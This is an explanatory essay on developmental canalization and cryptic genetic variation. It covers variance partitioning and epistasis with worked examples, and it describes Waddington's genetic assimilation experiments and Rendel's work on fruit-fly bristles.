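# Canalization, Hsp90 and the release of cryptic genetic variation

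## The genetic terms the argument needs

Individuals of one wild species tend to look much alike, although they carry different versions of many genes and grow up in different surroundings. Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite such differences. A disturbance of development, such as a severe mutation or a spell of heat, can reveal cryptic genetic variation, meaning inherited differences that previously had no visible effect. Much of the experimental work concerns Hsp90, a protein that many other proteins depend on. When experimenters impair it in fruit flies, plants or yeast, individuals that had looked alike often begin to differ, and some of the differences pass to their offspring.

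Ordinary mice nearly all have the same number of whiskers, but the number varies a good deal among mice with a mutation named *Tabby*. One would expect a mutation to change the number, but it is less obvious why it should make the mice differ from one another. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* credits the biologist Conrad Waddington and his contemporaries with the more general observation that individuals with a mutation of large effect tend to vary more than the wild type, the normal form of the species.

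A lack of genetic differences among normal individuals cannot be the reason. Cromie, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, compared eight yeast strains from sources such as palm wine, soil and oak bark, and counted about 270,000 single-letter differences in their DNA, roughly one for every 44 letters. Such differences can greatly change the effect of a mutation. Chandler, Chari and Dworkin (2013), in *Does your gene need a background check?*, describe two laboratory strains of fruit fly with normal-looking wings that differ somewhat in size and shape. The same mutation in a wing gene, *scalloped*, alters the wings of the two strains quite differently.

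In tomatoes, the extra variation of a mutant had a different source. *Genes for Yield Stability in Tomatoes* reports a field trial of 48 mutants of a single variety. The least stable mutant, now named *canalized-1*, produced both very small and normal-sized plants. The experimenters grew self-fertilized seed from five small plants and five large ones. The two sets of offspring did not differ in average or spread, which showed that the parents' difference in size was not inherited.

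A mutation can make individuals vary more either by exposing genetic differences among them or by making them more sensitive to their surroundings and to chance events during growth. Selection can change a population only through differences that offspring inherit, so it matters which of the two has happened. Geneticists distinguish them with a few terms and one equation.

### Alleles and the traits they affect

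A gene occupies a fixed place on a chromosome, called its locus, and the alternative DNA sequences that can occur there are called alleles. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Its phenotype is anything about it that can be observed or measured, such as how many whiskers it has or how fast it grows. In Mendel's peas, a wrinkled seed is a phenotype, and the genotype that produces it is two copies of the allele for wrinkling.

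Animals and most plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. An allele, or version of a gene, is dominant if one copy is enough to produce its full effect, and recessive if two copies are needed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, organisms with the genotype aa are 1 unit high, while Aa and AA organisms are both 2 units high, so A is dominant and a is recessive. The wavy coat of the Cornish Rex cat is recessive, so a cat with one copy of the allele has an ordinary coat but passes the allele, on average, to half its kittens.

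Recessive alleles are the most familiar inherited differences that can be present without a visible effect. If both parents are carriers, the effect can appear in their offspring without any disturbance of development. Anyone who claims that a disturbance exposed cryptic variation therefore has to rule out ordinary inbreeding as the cause.

### Where alleles come from and what becomes of them

*To the Root of the Curl* traces the Cornish Rex to a litter of barn cats in Cornwall in 1950 and treats its coat as a new mutation, a change in the DNA that had only just arisen. By contrast, ordinary cats already carried the allele for dilute, a pale coat colour, before breeders began to select for it. That allele is an example of standing variation, the genetic differences already present in a population.

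A population with enough standing variation can respond to selection at once, without waiting for new mutations. A maize experiment that began in 1896 and still continues shows how large that response can be. Breeders select for high or low oil and protein content, among other traits, and the strains have moved far beyond their ancestors with little sign of slowing. Paaby and Gibson argued in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* (2016) that only a very large number of loci, each with a small effect, can account for this. Schell, Mullis and Ehrenreich point out in *Modifiers of the Genotype–Phenotype Map* (2016) that natural selection may already have filtered standing variants but has not yet acted on new mutations, so a sample of standing variants can be a poor guide to new mutations.

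Chance also strongly affects what happens to an allele. Genetic drift is the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next. It occurs because a finite number of parents each pass on a random half of their alleles. In a population of 1,000 flies there are 2,000 copies of each gene, so a new mutation starts at a frequency of 1 in 2,000. If its carrier leaves two offspring, each has an even chance of inheriting the mutation, and there is a one in four chance that neither does. A slight benefit hardly changes these odds, so most new mutations with small benefits disappear.

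Drift alone changes the frequency of an allele that has no effect on survival or reproduction. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) use the standard result that, for such alleles, when mutations are rare, the number of loci whose mutant allele has frequency *p* is proportional to 1/*p*. Mutant alleles near 1 percent should then be about ten times as numerous as those near 10 percent. Most variants are rare, but a few drift up to high frequencies without being useful.

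Stabilizing selection is selection against individuals far from an intermediate trait value. For example, before modern medicine, very light and very heavy human babies died more often than babies of intermediate weight. Stabilizing selection keeps phenotypes similar but does not necessarily make genotypes similar. If each of two genes can add one unit to a height of 10 or subtract one unit from it, an individual with a plus at the first gene and a minus at the second has the same height, 10, as an individual with the reverse. Selection for a height of 10 favors both equally, although a cross between their lines can produce descendants of height 8 and 12. A population can therefore look uniform because opposite genetic effects cancel, even if nothing in its development suppresses those effects.

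### The genetic share of the variation

Variance is the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. Geneticists divide the variance of a phenotype, V_P, into parts:

V_P = V_G + V_E + V_G×E

Here V_G is the variance among the average phenotypes of different genotypes, and V_E is the variance due to the environment and to chance events during development. V_G×E is the variance due to gene-by-environment interaction, meaning that a change of environment affects some genotypes differently from others. Another term is needed if genotypes and environments are correlated, for instance if plants with alleles for large size tend to grow in richer soil. Experimenters can remove this term by assigning plants to soils at random.

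Suppose a field contains equal numbers of two plant genotypes, with half of each in dry soil and half in wet soil. Their average heights in centimetres are as follows.

| | Dry soil | Wet soil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 10 | 14 | 12 |
| Genotype 2 | 12 | 20 | 16 |
| Average | 11 | 17 | 14 |

Within each of the four groups, accidents of growth add a variance of 1. The genotype averages lie 2 cm from the overall mean of 14, so V_G is 4. The soil averages lie 3 cm from it, which gives a variance of 9, and adding the 1 from accidents of growth makes V_E 10. If the effects of genotype and soil were additive, the four groups would average 9, 15, 13 and 19 cm. Each real average differs from these by 1 cm, so V_G×E is 1, and V_P is 15. Heritability is the genetic share of the total variance, V_G/V_P, which here is 4/15, or about 0.27.

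If the whole field is wet, the two genotypes average 14 and 20 cm, V_G rises to 9, V_P is 10 and heritability is 0.9. If the whole field is dry, V_G is only 1, V_P is 2 and heritability is 0.5. The alleles are the same in both fields, but V_G is nine times as large in the wet one. Every claim that a disturbance releases genetic variation is likewise a claim that the same genotypes have a larger V_G under one condition than under another.

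Heritability is not enough to support such a claim, because it also depends on V_E. If more careful cultivation of the dry field cut V_E from 1 to 0.1, heritability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.91 with no change in V_G. Heritability also does not measure how much genes matter to a trait. *Genes, Heritability, ‘Race’, and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on the human hand. Genes cause people to grow five fingers, but much of the variation in the number comes from accidents with machines and power tools.

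The ratio V_G/V_P is heritability in the broad sense. Breeders mostly use a narrower one, for which they divide the genetic variance again:

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I

V_A, the additive variance, comes from the average effect of each allele, summed over all loci. V_D comes from dominance and V_I from interactions between genes. Parents pass on single alleles, and reproduction breaks up combinations of them, so the response to selection depends mainly on V_A. Narrow heritability is h² = V_A/V_P, where V_P is the total phenotypic variance. The expected response is R = h²S, where S is how far the chosen parents' mean exceeds the population mean. If the mean height is 14 cm, the chosen parents average 18 cm and h² is 0.5, the offspring should average 16 cm. Hill and colleagues give typical values of h² in animals: 0.46 for body form, 0.33 for physiology, 0.30 for behaviour and 0.26 for traits such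 as fertility and lifespan.

In the field of plants, genotype 2 was taller in both soils, but gene-by-environment interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. Cromie and colleagues found that the versions of the gene *WHI2* from two of their eight yeast strains sped up growth in ordinary rich medium and slowed it in the presence of cadmium. An allele can also have an effect in one environment and none in another, which Paaby and Gibson call conditional neutrality. They cite a study of nematode worms that mapped loci affecting gene activity. The effect depended on temperature for 59 percent of the 308 loci that affected genes elsewhere in the genome, but for only 8 percent of the 188 loci that affected a gene at their own position.

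### When one gene's effect depends on another

Epistasis is the same sort of dependence with another gene in place of the soil. Yeast cells can live with a single copy of each gene, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Let one gene have the alleles a and A, and another the alleles b and B, and suppose that the cells grow at these rates, in arbitrary units:

| | With b | With B |
|---|---|---|
| With a | 10 | 10 |
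| With A | 10 | 12 |

Allele A adds two units of growth in a cell that carries B and none in a cell that carries b. If every cell in a population carries b, half can have A and half a, and all will grow alike, so V_G is zero. If every cell carries B instead, the same mix of A and a produces two classes of cell that differ by two units, and V_G is 1.

An allele's effect can depend to varying degrees on the genetic background, meaning the alleles at all the other genes. Schell and colleagues would call it magnitude epistasis if A added one unit with b and two with B, and sign epistasis if A subtracted one unit with b and added two with B. Masking close to the case in the table also occurs in real animals. *Five genetic variants explain over 70% of hair coat pheomelanin intensity variation* describes dogs in which two copies of a cream allele at one locus almost entirely mask the effect of a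 red allele at another.

Epistasis between genes is easily confused with the interaction variance V_I, which also depends on allele frequencies. When A and B each have a frequency of one half, the table gives a V_G of 0.75. Each allele then adds one unit on average across backgrounds, and these average effects account for 0.50 of the 0.75, an additive share of two thirds. With the same interaction between the genes, the additive share rises to about 95 percent when A and B each have a frequency of 0.9 and falls to about 18 percent when each has a frequency of 0.1.

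Hill and colleagues focus on this distinction. They find that additive variance usually accounts for more than half of V_G and often for nearly all of it. Across 86 human traits, for example, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that purely additive effects would produce. They attribute this largely to the many alleles at very low or very high frequencies, which in most of their models leave little interaction variance even when genes interact strongly. Finding mostly additive variance is therefore weak evidence against epistasis.

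In the yeast data of Cromie and colleagues, by contrast, genetic differences accounted for 95 to 99 percent of the variance among 9,344 crossed strains across ten growth conditions, but additive effects accounted for only 38 to 76 percent. Dominance cannot explain the difference, because the strains had one copy of each gene per cell. The researchers suggest that interactions between genes do, although they found few strong interactions between pairs of loci. The strains also came from a cross of eight founders, so they carried few very rare alleles, which may explain part of the contrast with natural populations.

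### Proteins and chaperones

A protein is a chain of amino acids whose order a gene specifies. Protein folding is the process in which the chain takes on the three-dimensional shape that most proteins need to work. A chaperone is a protein that helps other proteins fold or keep their shape without becoming part of them.

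## Waddington's canalization and how it is measured

By 1942 most biologists had abandoned the inheritance of acquired characters, the idea that changes in an animal's body during its life can pass to its offspring. Naturalists gave it up reluctantly, because it easily explained why animals suit their surroundings. One puzzling case was the ostrich, which has hard pads of skin where its body presses on the ground when it squats. Rubbing thickens skin, so an adult might well acquire such pads, but the chick hatches with them.

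Conrad Waddington, an English embryologist and geneticist, offered an explanation that year in a short article in *Nature*. He argued that natural selection adjusts development "to bring about one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". One reason to think so was that the wild type varies less than mutants. Another was the way embryos develop. Waddington (1956) wrote in *The Role of Genes in the Epigenetic System* that a mass of tissue in a normal fly turns into a leg or a wing, and is difficult to turn into something intermediate. After a mild disturbance, the tissue tends to return to its normal course.

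Nanjundiah (2010), in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*, explains why selection would have this effect. If individuals with the wild-type form survive and reproduce better than others, an allele that makes more individuals develop that form, whatever other alleles they carry, tends to spread. Selection therefore affects both the result of development and how reliably development reaches it. The advantage of such an allele shrinks as development becomes more reliable. If malformed animals leave no offspring, an allele that cuts their share from 4 percent to 1 percent increases reproduction by about 3 percent, but one that cuts it from 0.4 to 0.1 percent increases it by only 0.3 percent. Models of how canalization evolves have to deal with this weakening of selection.

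The ostrich's pads could have become hereditary in three steps. First, its ancestors' skin thickened in response to rubbing. Selection then canalized this response, so that a pad of the right size formed whether the bird rubbed its skin a little or a lot. Finally, a genetic change could replace rubbing as the trigger. In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington restated the proposal that an adaptive reaction to unusual circumstances might become so canalized that it continued after circumstances returned to normal. He tested it by breeding from flies he had exposed to heat.

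### The epigenetic landscape

Waddington compared development to a landscape in 1940, and the best-known drawing of it appeared in his book *The strategy of the genes* (1957). The drawing shows a ball about to roll down a slope whose valleys fork on the way to the bottom. According to the University of Edinburgh's note on its print of the drawing, the ball's course represents the developmental history of a cell in an embryo. Waddington called a valley a creode, from the Greek for "necessary" and "path". If a creode has steep sides, a ball knocked sideways rolls back to the valley floor and reaches the same end point, unless the knock is hard enough to send it over the ridge into another valley.

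In this picture, timing matters because a slight push near a fork can decide which valley the ball enters. Waddington's 1956 chapter describes experiments in which researchers briefly exposed fly pupae to nearly lethal temperatures. Depending on its timing, the shock produced broadened, narrowed or shortened wings, much like those of known mutants. To imitate a given mutant, the shock usually worked best at, or just before, the time when the mutant's own development visibly departed from normal.

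Waddington's landscape is a less reliable guide to genetic differences than to environmental disturbances. A companion drawing shows the surface from below, held in place by ropes tied to pegs. The pegs stand for genes and the ropes for their chemical effects. A spell of cold pushes the ball, but a mutation changes a peg and may reshape the surface. Steep valley sides protect against pushes, but their steepness doesn't show whether the valley would keep its shape after losing a peg, which depends on the other ropes. *Phenotypic Plasticity, Developmental Instability, and Robustness* makes a related distinction. Genes and environments can differ among individuals and so cause variation, and they can also change how the developmental system responds to such differences. The landscape also has no units, so it provides no measure of how canalized a trait is.

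### Canalized against what?

In *A population genetic theory of canalization*, Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997) define canalization as the suppression of phenotypic variation. They distinguish genetic canalization, which is insensitivity to mutations, from environmental canalization, which is insensitivity to environmental factors. Biologists call the buffering of small accidents within a single developing body developmental stability (Pélabon et al., 2010). Buffering reduces the effect that a given difference has on a trait.

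| | What stays the same | What differs | What remains small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic canalization | Environment | Genotype | Differences between the averages of genotypes |
| Environmental canalization | Genotype | Environment | Differences between one genotype's averages in several environments |
| Developmental stability | Genotype and environment | Accidents of growth | Differences between copies of the same part |

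A fly's left and right wings have the same genes, barring mutations in the body's own cells, and develop in nearly the same surroundings, so biologists use the differences between them to measure random errors in development. Dworkin (2005), in *Canalization, Cryptic Variation, and Developmental Buffering*, describes this as a general assumption rather than an established fact. The measure is based on how much these differences vary among individuals, because a consistent asymmetry, as in the human heart, is part of normal development.

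A trait can resist one cause of variation but not another. For instance, the tomato mutation *canalized-1* evidently made growth more sensitive to soil, weather or accident, but there was no sign that it exposed inherited differences.

Wagner and colleagues also distinguish variation, the differences actually present among individuals, from variability, the tendency of a trait to differ if its causes change. Salt is soluble even when none of it is dissolved. Similarly, genetically identical plants have no genetic variation in height, but a mutation might still change the height of any of them considerably.

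Canalization is low variability, meaning a low tendency to vary, but an experimenter can observe only the variation that is present. Suppose that the genetic variance of height is 1 in one population and 4 in another. Development in the first population may reduce the effects of alleles more strongly, or that population may have fewer different alleles. To tell which, an experimenter would have to introduce the same genetic differences into both populations.

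### Other reasons for constancy

Homeostasis keeps a condition in the body steady by continual correction, as when a mammal shivers in the cold. Canalization concerns the outcome of development. The two can be hard to separate because a steady condition inside an embryo helps produce a constant adult, but canalization does not require continual correction. Waddington's chapter gives an example from the fly's eye. A fly needs the gene *vermilion* to make its brown eye pigment. Occasionally, in a fly with one working copy, a dividing cell loses that copy, and the cell's descendants form a patch of the eye without one. With most eye-colour genes such a patch has a visibly abnormal colour, but a *vermilion* patch looks normal because neighbouring cells make the substance it lacks, which diffuses into it. The eye develops its usual colour even though nothing detects and corrects a shortage. The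 protection fails when every cell lacks a working copy.

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype to produce different phenotypes in different environments. A trait can be both plastic and environmentally canalized, although one common definition treats the two as opposites. For example, a female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on how she is fed, but small differences in feeding or temperature do not usually produce a bee halfway between the two. In the landscape, diet determines which of two valleys development follows, and both valleys may have steep sides. The ostrich's pads, in Waddington's account, also began as a plastic response, which selection then canalized. Calling a trait canalized therefore means little without specifying the disturbance and its range.

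A lack of genetic variation can also make individuals alike. Breeders produce inbred lines by mating close relatives for many generations, until the members of a line carry nearly the same alleles. Their uniformity is not evidence of buffering, and a disturbance that removed buffering would expose no inherited differences among them. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes Waddington's 1957 book, in which he reports that his selection experiments failed when he began with inbred lines. He concluded that the process used genetic variation already present in the original stock. The failure does not show whether the inbred flies were more or less canalized than others.

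### Four bristles on a fly

Dominance is the hardest of these ideas to separate from canalization. It describes how two alleles at the same locus combine, whereas canalization can apply to differences at any locus and in the environment. But Waddington regarded dominance as a result of canalization. He had described the wing abnormalities caused by recessive mutations in some thirty fly genes, and he thought a single mutant copy did not disturb development enough to cross a threshold.

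J. M. Rendel tested such an explanation on bristles. The scutellum, a small plate at the back of a fruit fly's thorax, normally carries four large bristles. Flies with a mutation in the gene *scute* have fewer, and the number varies from fly to fly. Because bristles come in whole numbers, the count is only a crude measure of the genes' effects. In *Variation and Dominance at the Scute Locus in Drosophila Melanogaster*, Rendel (1959) worked out an underlying scale on which the effects of alleles add up.

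One can build such a scale from the share of flies in each class. Suppose that the amount of some bristle-forming substance varies among flies along a bell curve, and that a fly gains a bristle each time the amount passes a threshold. In an imaginary wild-type stock, one fly in a thousand has three bristles or fewer and one in a thousand has five or more. Those thresholds lie about 3.1 standard deviations below and above the mean, so the range of amounts that gives four bristles is 6.2 standard deviations wide. In an imaginary *scute* stock, 16 percent of flies have fewer than two bristles, 68 percent have two and 16 percent have more, so the range that gives two bristles is only 2 standard deviations wide. If the amounts vary equally in both stocks, it takes about three times as large a change to carry a fly across the four-bristle range as across the two-bristle range, and canalization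 at four bristles means that its range is unusually wide in this way.

Rendel found that, on his underlying scale, the first normal copy of *scute* had about six times the effect of the second, so the normal allele was only partly dominant. In ordinary stocks, though, it looked completely dominant because flies with one copy and flies with two both fell within the wide four-bristle range. Canalization accounts for part of this apparent dominance, and the unequal effects of the two copies account for the rest.

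The same experiments bear on why mutants vary so much. The geneticists Dun and Fraser had proposed that the normal allele of a major gene keeps a trait constant. They thought that each copy of the *Tabby* mutation in mice made whisker number less canalized. *Selection for and against a canalized phenotype in Drosophila melanogaster* contrasts this with Rendel's finding that bristle number was canalized at four in both wild-type and *scute* flies. His evidence suggested that canalization depended on how many bristles a fly had rather than on which allele of *scute* it carried.

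A mutation can therefore expose inherited differences without damaging any buffering mechanism. Two flies that differ by one unit on the underlying scale will both have four bristles if they are in the middle of the four-bristle range, which is six units wide. If a mutation lowers both by five units, they may fall on opposite sides of a threshold, so that one has two bristles and the other has one. The inherited difference becomes visible because the mutation has moved both flies to a part of the scale where a small difference can change the number of bristles.

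Rendel, Sheldon and Finlay (1965), in *Canalisation of Development of Scutellar Bristles in Drosophila*, attributed the wide range to regulation of the *scute* locus, with development adjusting the gene's activity to offset other differences. Sheldon (1968), in *Studies on The Scutellar Bristles of Drosophila Melanogaster*, interpreted further selection experiments in the same way. He thought selection had probably changed bristle number through genes of minor effect rather than through different normal versions of *scute*.

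Rendel and Sheldon (1960), in *Selection for Canalization of the Scute Phenotype in Drosophila Melanogaster*, selected *scute* flies for low variance in bristle number and obtained flies canalized at about two bristles instead of four. Selection for high variance appeared to fail, but those lines were much more sensitive to rearing temperature than the low-variance lines or wild-type flies. The experiment is good evidence that selection can canalize a trait at a new value, at least when an experimenter selects directly for uniformity, which natural selection may seldom do.

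A trait's average and its canalization can also change separately. *Decanalization of scutellar bristle number in Drosophila* compares two populations selected for extra bristles. Their averages were no longer at the normal level, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. The experimenters therefore replaced the normal *scute* allele with a partly functional one, which let them compare the populations at the wild-type bristle number. One population differed from unselected flies in its average but was about as stable. The other regulated bristle number much less well, and the alleles responsible had been rare in the original stock.

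Whittle (1998) accepted that bristle number is largely invariant and that mutations can reveal cryptic differences at other loci, but concluded that calling the trait canalized does not help research. The objection has some merit, because "canalized at four" describes the shape of the relation between genotype and bristle number without identifying the mechanism. The description is still useful because it can be tested against how flies respond to selection.

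### What a fair comparison requires

With traits such as height there are no thresholds to count, and Dworkin found that biologists used two different definitions. One concerns a genotype's average. If μ_j,1 and μ_j,2 are the averages of genotype *j* in environments 1 and 2, the measure is

C_j = |μ_j,1 − μ_j,2|

and a small C_j means strong canalization. The other definition concerns the spread among individuals of the same genotype. It uses the coefficient of variation, CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

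V_j = |CV_j,1 − CV_j,2|

In the earlier example, plants of genotype 1 averaged 10 cm tall in dry soil and 14 cm in wet soil, while those of genotype 2 averaged 12 cm and 20 cm. C is therefore 4 cm for genotype 1 and 8 cm for genotype 2, so genotype 1 is more canalized against changes in soil moisture. Accidents of growth gave each group a standard deviation of 1 cm. For genotype 1, the CV falls from 10 percent in dry soil to about 7 percent in wet soil, so V is about 3 percentage points. The CV falls only because the plants are taller, since the standard deviation is the same in both soils. Dworkin considered it unsettled which definition was correct and recommended using both.

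Most experiments look for a release of genetic variation, that is, a rise in V_G. Here too, a change in the mean can be mistaken for a change in canalization. Suppose three genotypes average 9, 10 and 11 cm in poor soil, and rich soil doubles the height of every plant. The averages become 18, 20 and 22 cm, and the variance among them quadruples. But the genotypes differ exactly as much as before relative to the mean, so V_G has risen only because the plants are larger, without any release of hidden variation.

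Dividing by the mean, or taking logarithms of the heights, removes this effect. In the two-genotype example, V_G rose from 1 in dry soil to 9 in wet soil, but the squared CV among the genotype averages rose less than fourfold, so much of the ninefold increase came from the greater average height. Dworkin provisionally recommends taking the logarithm of each genotype's average, measuring its distance from the mean of those logarithms in the same environment, and comparing these distances. With natural logarithms, the distance in the example rose from 0.09 in dry soil to 0.18 in wet soil, so some increase remains.

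No single correction suits every trait. Logarithms are appropriate if growth multiplies differences, but not if accidents add the same number of centimetres to small and large plants. They also don't help with bristle counts when every fly has four bristles, because no transformation can reveal variation among identical counts. A release of variation that appears on only one scale is weak evidence unless there is a biological reason to prefer that scale.

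Gene-by-environment interaction is not enough either. If one genotype averages 10 cm in dry soil and 12 cm in wet soil, and another averages 12 cm in dry soil and 10 cm in wet soil, the interaction is strong but the spread among genotypes is the same in both soils. Dworkin therefore calls for a separate test of whether the spread has increased.

An experiment can miss a canalized trait if it compares the wrong environments. Dworkin imagines four environments along a gradient, with genotypes much alike in the middle two and widely spread at both ends. Comparing the middle two, or the two extremes, shows no change in the spread, while any of the other four pairs reveals the difference. An experimenter using only two environments therefore needs to know beforehand that one is within the normal range and the other outside it, so it is better to test more than two.

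Dworkin insists that canalization is a property of a genotype, not of a species or population, so an experimenter has to raise the same genotypes, or very close relatives, in each condition. Measuring a thousand flies from two inbred lines gives good estimates for those two genotypes, but the sample size for a claim about genotypes in general is two. The lines should also be unrelated. By this standard, the two plant genotypes could illustrate a release of cryptic genetic variation but not demonstrate it.

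If the disturbance is a mutation, the mutant and normal flies must also match at their other genes. Otherwise those genes may cause the difference in spread. Experimenters match them by repeatedly crossing mutant flies to an inbred line, and Dworkin estimates that ten generations replace about 90 percent of the genome. They must repeat this with many lines to find out whether the mutation exposes inherited differences. Even then, a test on the line averages may miss a real release of variation unless there are a great many lines, so a negative result from a small experiment is weak evidence about whether a trait is canalized.

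## Genetic assimilation of a stress response

Waddington used the term genetic assimilation for the process that might have made the ostrich's pads hereditary. Experimenters can imitate it by selecting for a trait that at first appears only in response to a stimulus, until it appears without the stimulus. Waddington did this twice with fruit flies, once with a wing defect caused by heat and once with a more drastic change of the body caused by ether.

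### Crossveinless wings

Two short crossveins join the long veins of a fruit fly's wing. In flies with a mutation named *crossveinless*, they are missing or broken. Waddington could produce the same defect in flies without the mutation by keeping pupae at 40 °C for four hours. Biologists call such an imitation of a mutant a phenocopy. His flies descended from wild ones caught in Edinburgh, and none had the defect when he raised them at the usual 25 °C.

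He heated pupae in every generation and kept two lines. In one he bred only from flies with any disturbance of the posterior crossvein, even a small gap. In the other he bred only from heated flies with normal wings. At first he heated pupae 17 to 23 hours after they had formed, and 747 of 2,213 flies, or 34 percent, had the defect. He then found that heat worked best between 21 and 23 hours, and he used only pupae of that age from the fifth generation on.

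| Generation | Crossveinless after heat, bred from affected flies | Crossveinless after heat, bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 21 | 97% | 27% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

The rate nearly doubled in both lines between generations 4 and 5, so most of that jump must come from the better timing. The lines then moved apart, although the line bred from normal flies partly reversed course after generation 16. Waddington had no good explanation for the reversal.

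He also raised some flies of the first line without heat in each generation. A few first showed the defect in generation 14, and 1 to 2 percent had it by generation 16. He mated these flies in pairs and selected among their descendants, producing four "high" lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies had broken or missing crossveins at 25 °C without any heat shock. *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character* (Waddington, 1951), a preliminary note, gives slightly different figures, with a starting rate of about 40 percent and the first unheated crossveinless flies in generation 12.

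Waddington suspected a single gene in that note, but his later crosses pointed to several. About 40 percent of the males that inherited the X chromosome of one high line were crossveinless, compared with 2 of 480 males with a different X. The known *crossveinless* gene is also on the X chromosome, but parts of the high-line X far from that gene had an effect too, as did the third chromosome. The defect was nearly dominant in crosses with normal-winged flies from the same selected stock, but nearly recessive in crosses with the line selected for normal wings. This is expected if the effects of many alleles add up and the line selected for normal wings had few of them.

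### Flies with a second thorax

A fly has one pair of wings and, on the next segment of the thorax behind them, a pair of halteres, small organs that it uses for balance. Mutations of the *bithorax* type turn this segment into something like a copy of the winged one, and in extreme cases the fly has four wings. Ether vapour can have the same effect on a normal embryo.

In an experiment published in 1956, Waddington treated fly embryos with ether and bred repeatedly from the adults that developed wing-like halteres. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* reports that such flies appeared among untreated individuals in fewer than 30 generations. Other researchers repeated the selection in 1996, exposing embryos to ether for ten minutes about three hours after the eggs were laid. The share of affected adults rose from 13 to about 45 percent in eight generations, and it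 fell when the researchers bred from unaffected flies instead. Certain variants of the gene *Ultrabithorax*, which helps give the haltere segment its identity, became much more common as the response increased.

Waddington's own stock had a more complicated basis. In *The genetic basis of the 'Assimilated Bithorax' stock* (1957), he found genes on all the chromosomes that acted directly on the flies carrying them, and a recessive condition on the X chromosome that acted through the mother. Females with two copies of this condition had some bithorax offspring even when the rest of their genes came from wild-type flies.

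### A threshold that heat lowers

Many genes affect both traits, yet to a first approximation each trait is either present or absent. The usual explanation resembles Rendel's treatment of bristles. Each fly has a liability, an unseen quantity to which many genes and accidents of development contribute, and the trait appears if the liability exceeds a threshold. *Evolution of genetic assimilation*, a diagram of the model for crossveinless wings, treats liability as the concentration of a substance, which varies from fly to fly. Heat lowers the concentration needed to produce the defect, and selection raises the average concentration.

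Suppose liability follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without heat, the threshold is 3, so 0.13 percent of flies show the trait. Heat lowers the threshold to 0.25, so 40 percent show it. Let the narrow-sense heritability of liability be 0.5.

The expected response is again R = h²S. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, S, the lead of the chosen parents over the population mean, is the height of the curve at the threshold divided by the share of individuals above it. Here that is 0.387/0.401, or 0.96. Half of this passes to the offspring, so their mean liability is 0.48. The heat threshold of 0.25 is now below the mean, and 59 percent of heated flies respond. Repeating the calculation, with the variance held constant, gives these figures:

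| Rounds of selection | Mean liability | Trait with heat | Trait without heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 59% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 71% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.05 | 79% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1.23 | 84% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 1.38 | 87% | 5.3% |

After five rounds of selection, the trait is about forty times as common among unheated flies as it was at the start, although the breeder never selected flies for showing it without heat. The thresholds have stayed the same, but the alleles that help heated flies cross the lower one also bring unheated flies closer to the higher one.

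Progress slows because selection is weak when the breeder accepts 87 percent of flies. But enough unheated flies now show the trait to breed from, and they come from the far end of the curve. If the breeder mates only these, the unheated rate rises from 5 to about 27 percent in one generation and to 50 percent in the next. Waddington's procedure had the same two stages. His unheated rate was still only 1 or 2 percent when he began to mate unheated crossveinless flies with each other, and most of the rise came afterwards.

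The model can also explain why the defect was absent from his unheated founding stock. In generation 16, about 85 percent of heated flies and 1 to 2 percent of unheated flies were crossveinless, which puts the two thresholds roughly 3.2 standard deviations apart. If they were equally far apart at the start, when a third or more of heated flies responded, only one unheated fly in several thousand would have had the defect, and a breeder could easily have missed it.

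In the example, only one or two unheated flies in a thousand exceed the threshold of 3, whereas heat makes the same inherited differences visible in a large part of the population. A breeder who could find the rare unheated flies would not need heat. Their mean liability is nearly 3.3, so breeding from them would shift the population more than three times as far in one generation as breeding from heat responders does.

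The model holds variance constant for simplicity, but selection tends to reduce the genetic variance of liability, which would slow the response. The model also assumes that any allele that raises the response to the stress brings flies closer to showing the trait under normal conditions. An X-linked condition in the bithorax stock was an exception. It produced bithorax flies without ether, but after ether treatment, the offspring of mothers with the condition showed the trait no more often than genetically similar flies from other mothers, so selection among treated flies would not have favoured it. A single scale of liability is therefore too simple for this stock.

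Waddington expected more than a shift along a scale. He thought that, as with the ostrich's pads, selection would canalize the new form and a genetic switch would replace the stimulus. He found little evidence of such a switch in the crossveinless lines, because he could not cleanly separate genes that acted as a switch from genes that stabilized the result. The high lines were also still sensitive to temperature. At 18 °C nearly all their flies were crossveinless, but at 25 °C only 67 percent of the flies in one line had the defect. The threshold model explains why the defect outlasted the heat treatment without assuming that heat destroyed any buffering or that selection canalized the new wing. Assimilation is therefore weak evidence for canalization, even though Waddington arrived at it by thinking about canalization.

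### Why this is not the inheritance of acquired characters

Offspring inherit alleles that made their parent likely to develop a broken crossvein in response to heat. The parent carried those alleles before Waddington heated it, and the broken crossvein itself has no effect on the offspring. If he had bred from all the heated flies, regardless of their wings, the model would predict no change from one generation to the next.

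The line he bred from normal flies is good evidence for this explanation. Its pupae received the same heat as the other line's in every generation, yet the share of flies with the defect fell from 34 percent in generation 5 to 7 percent in generation 16. If heat had produced a hereditary tendency to lose crossveins, the defect should have become more common in both lines.

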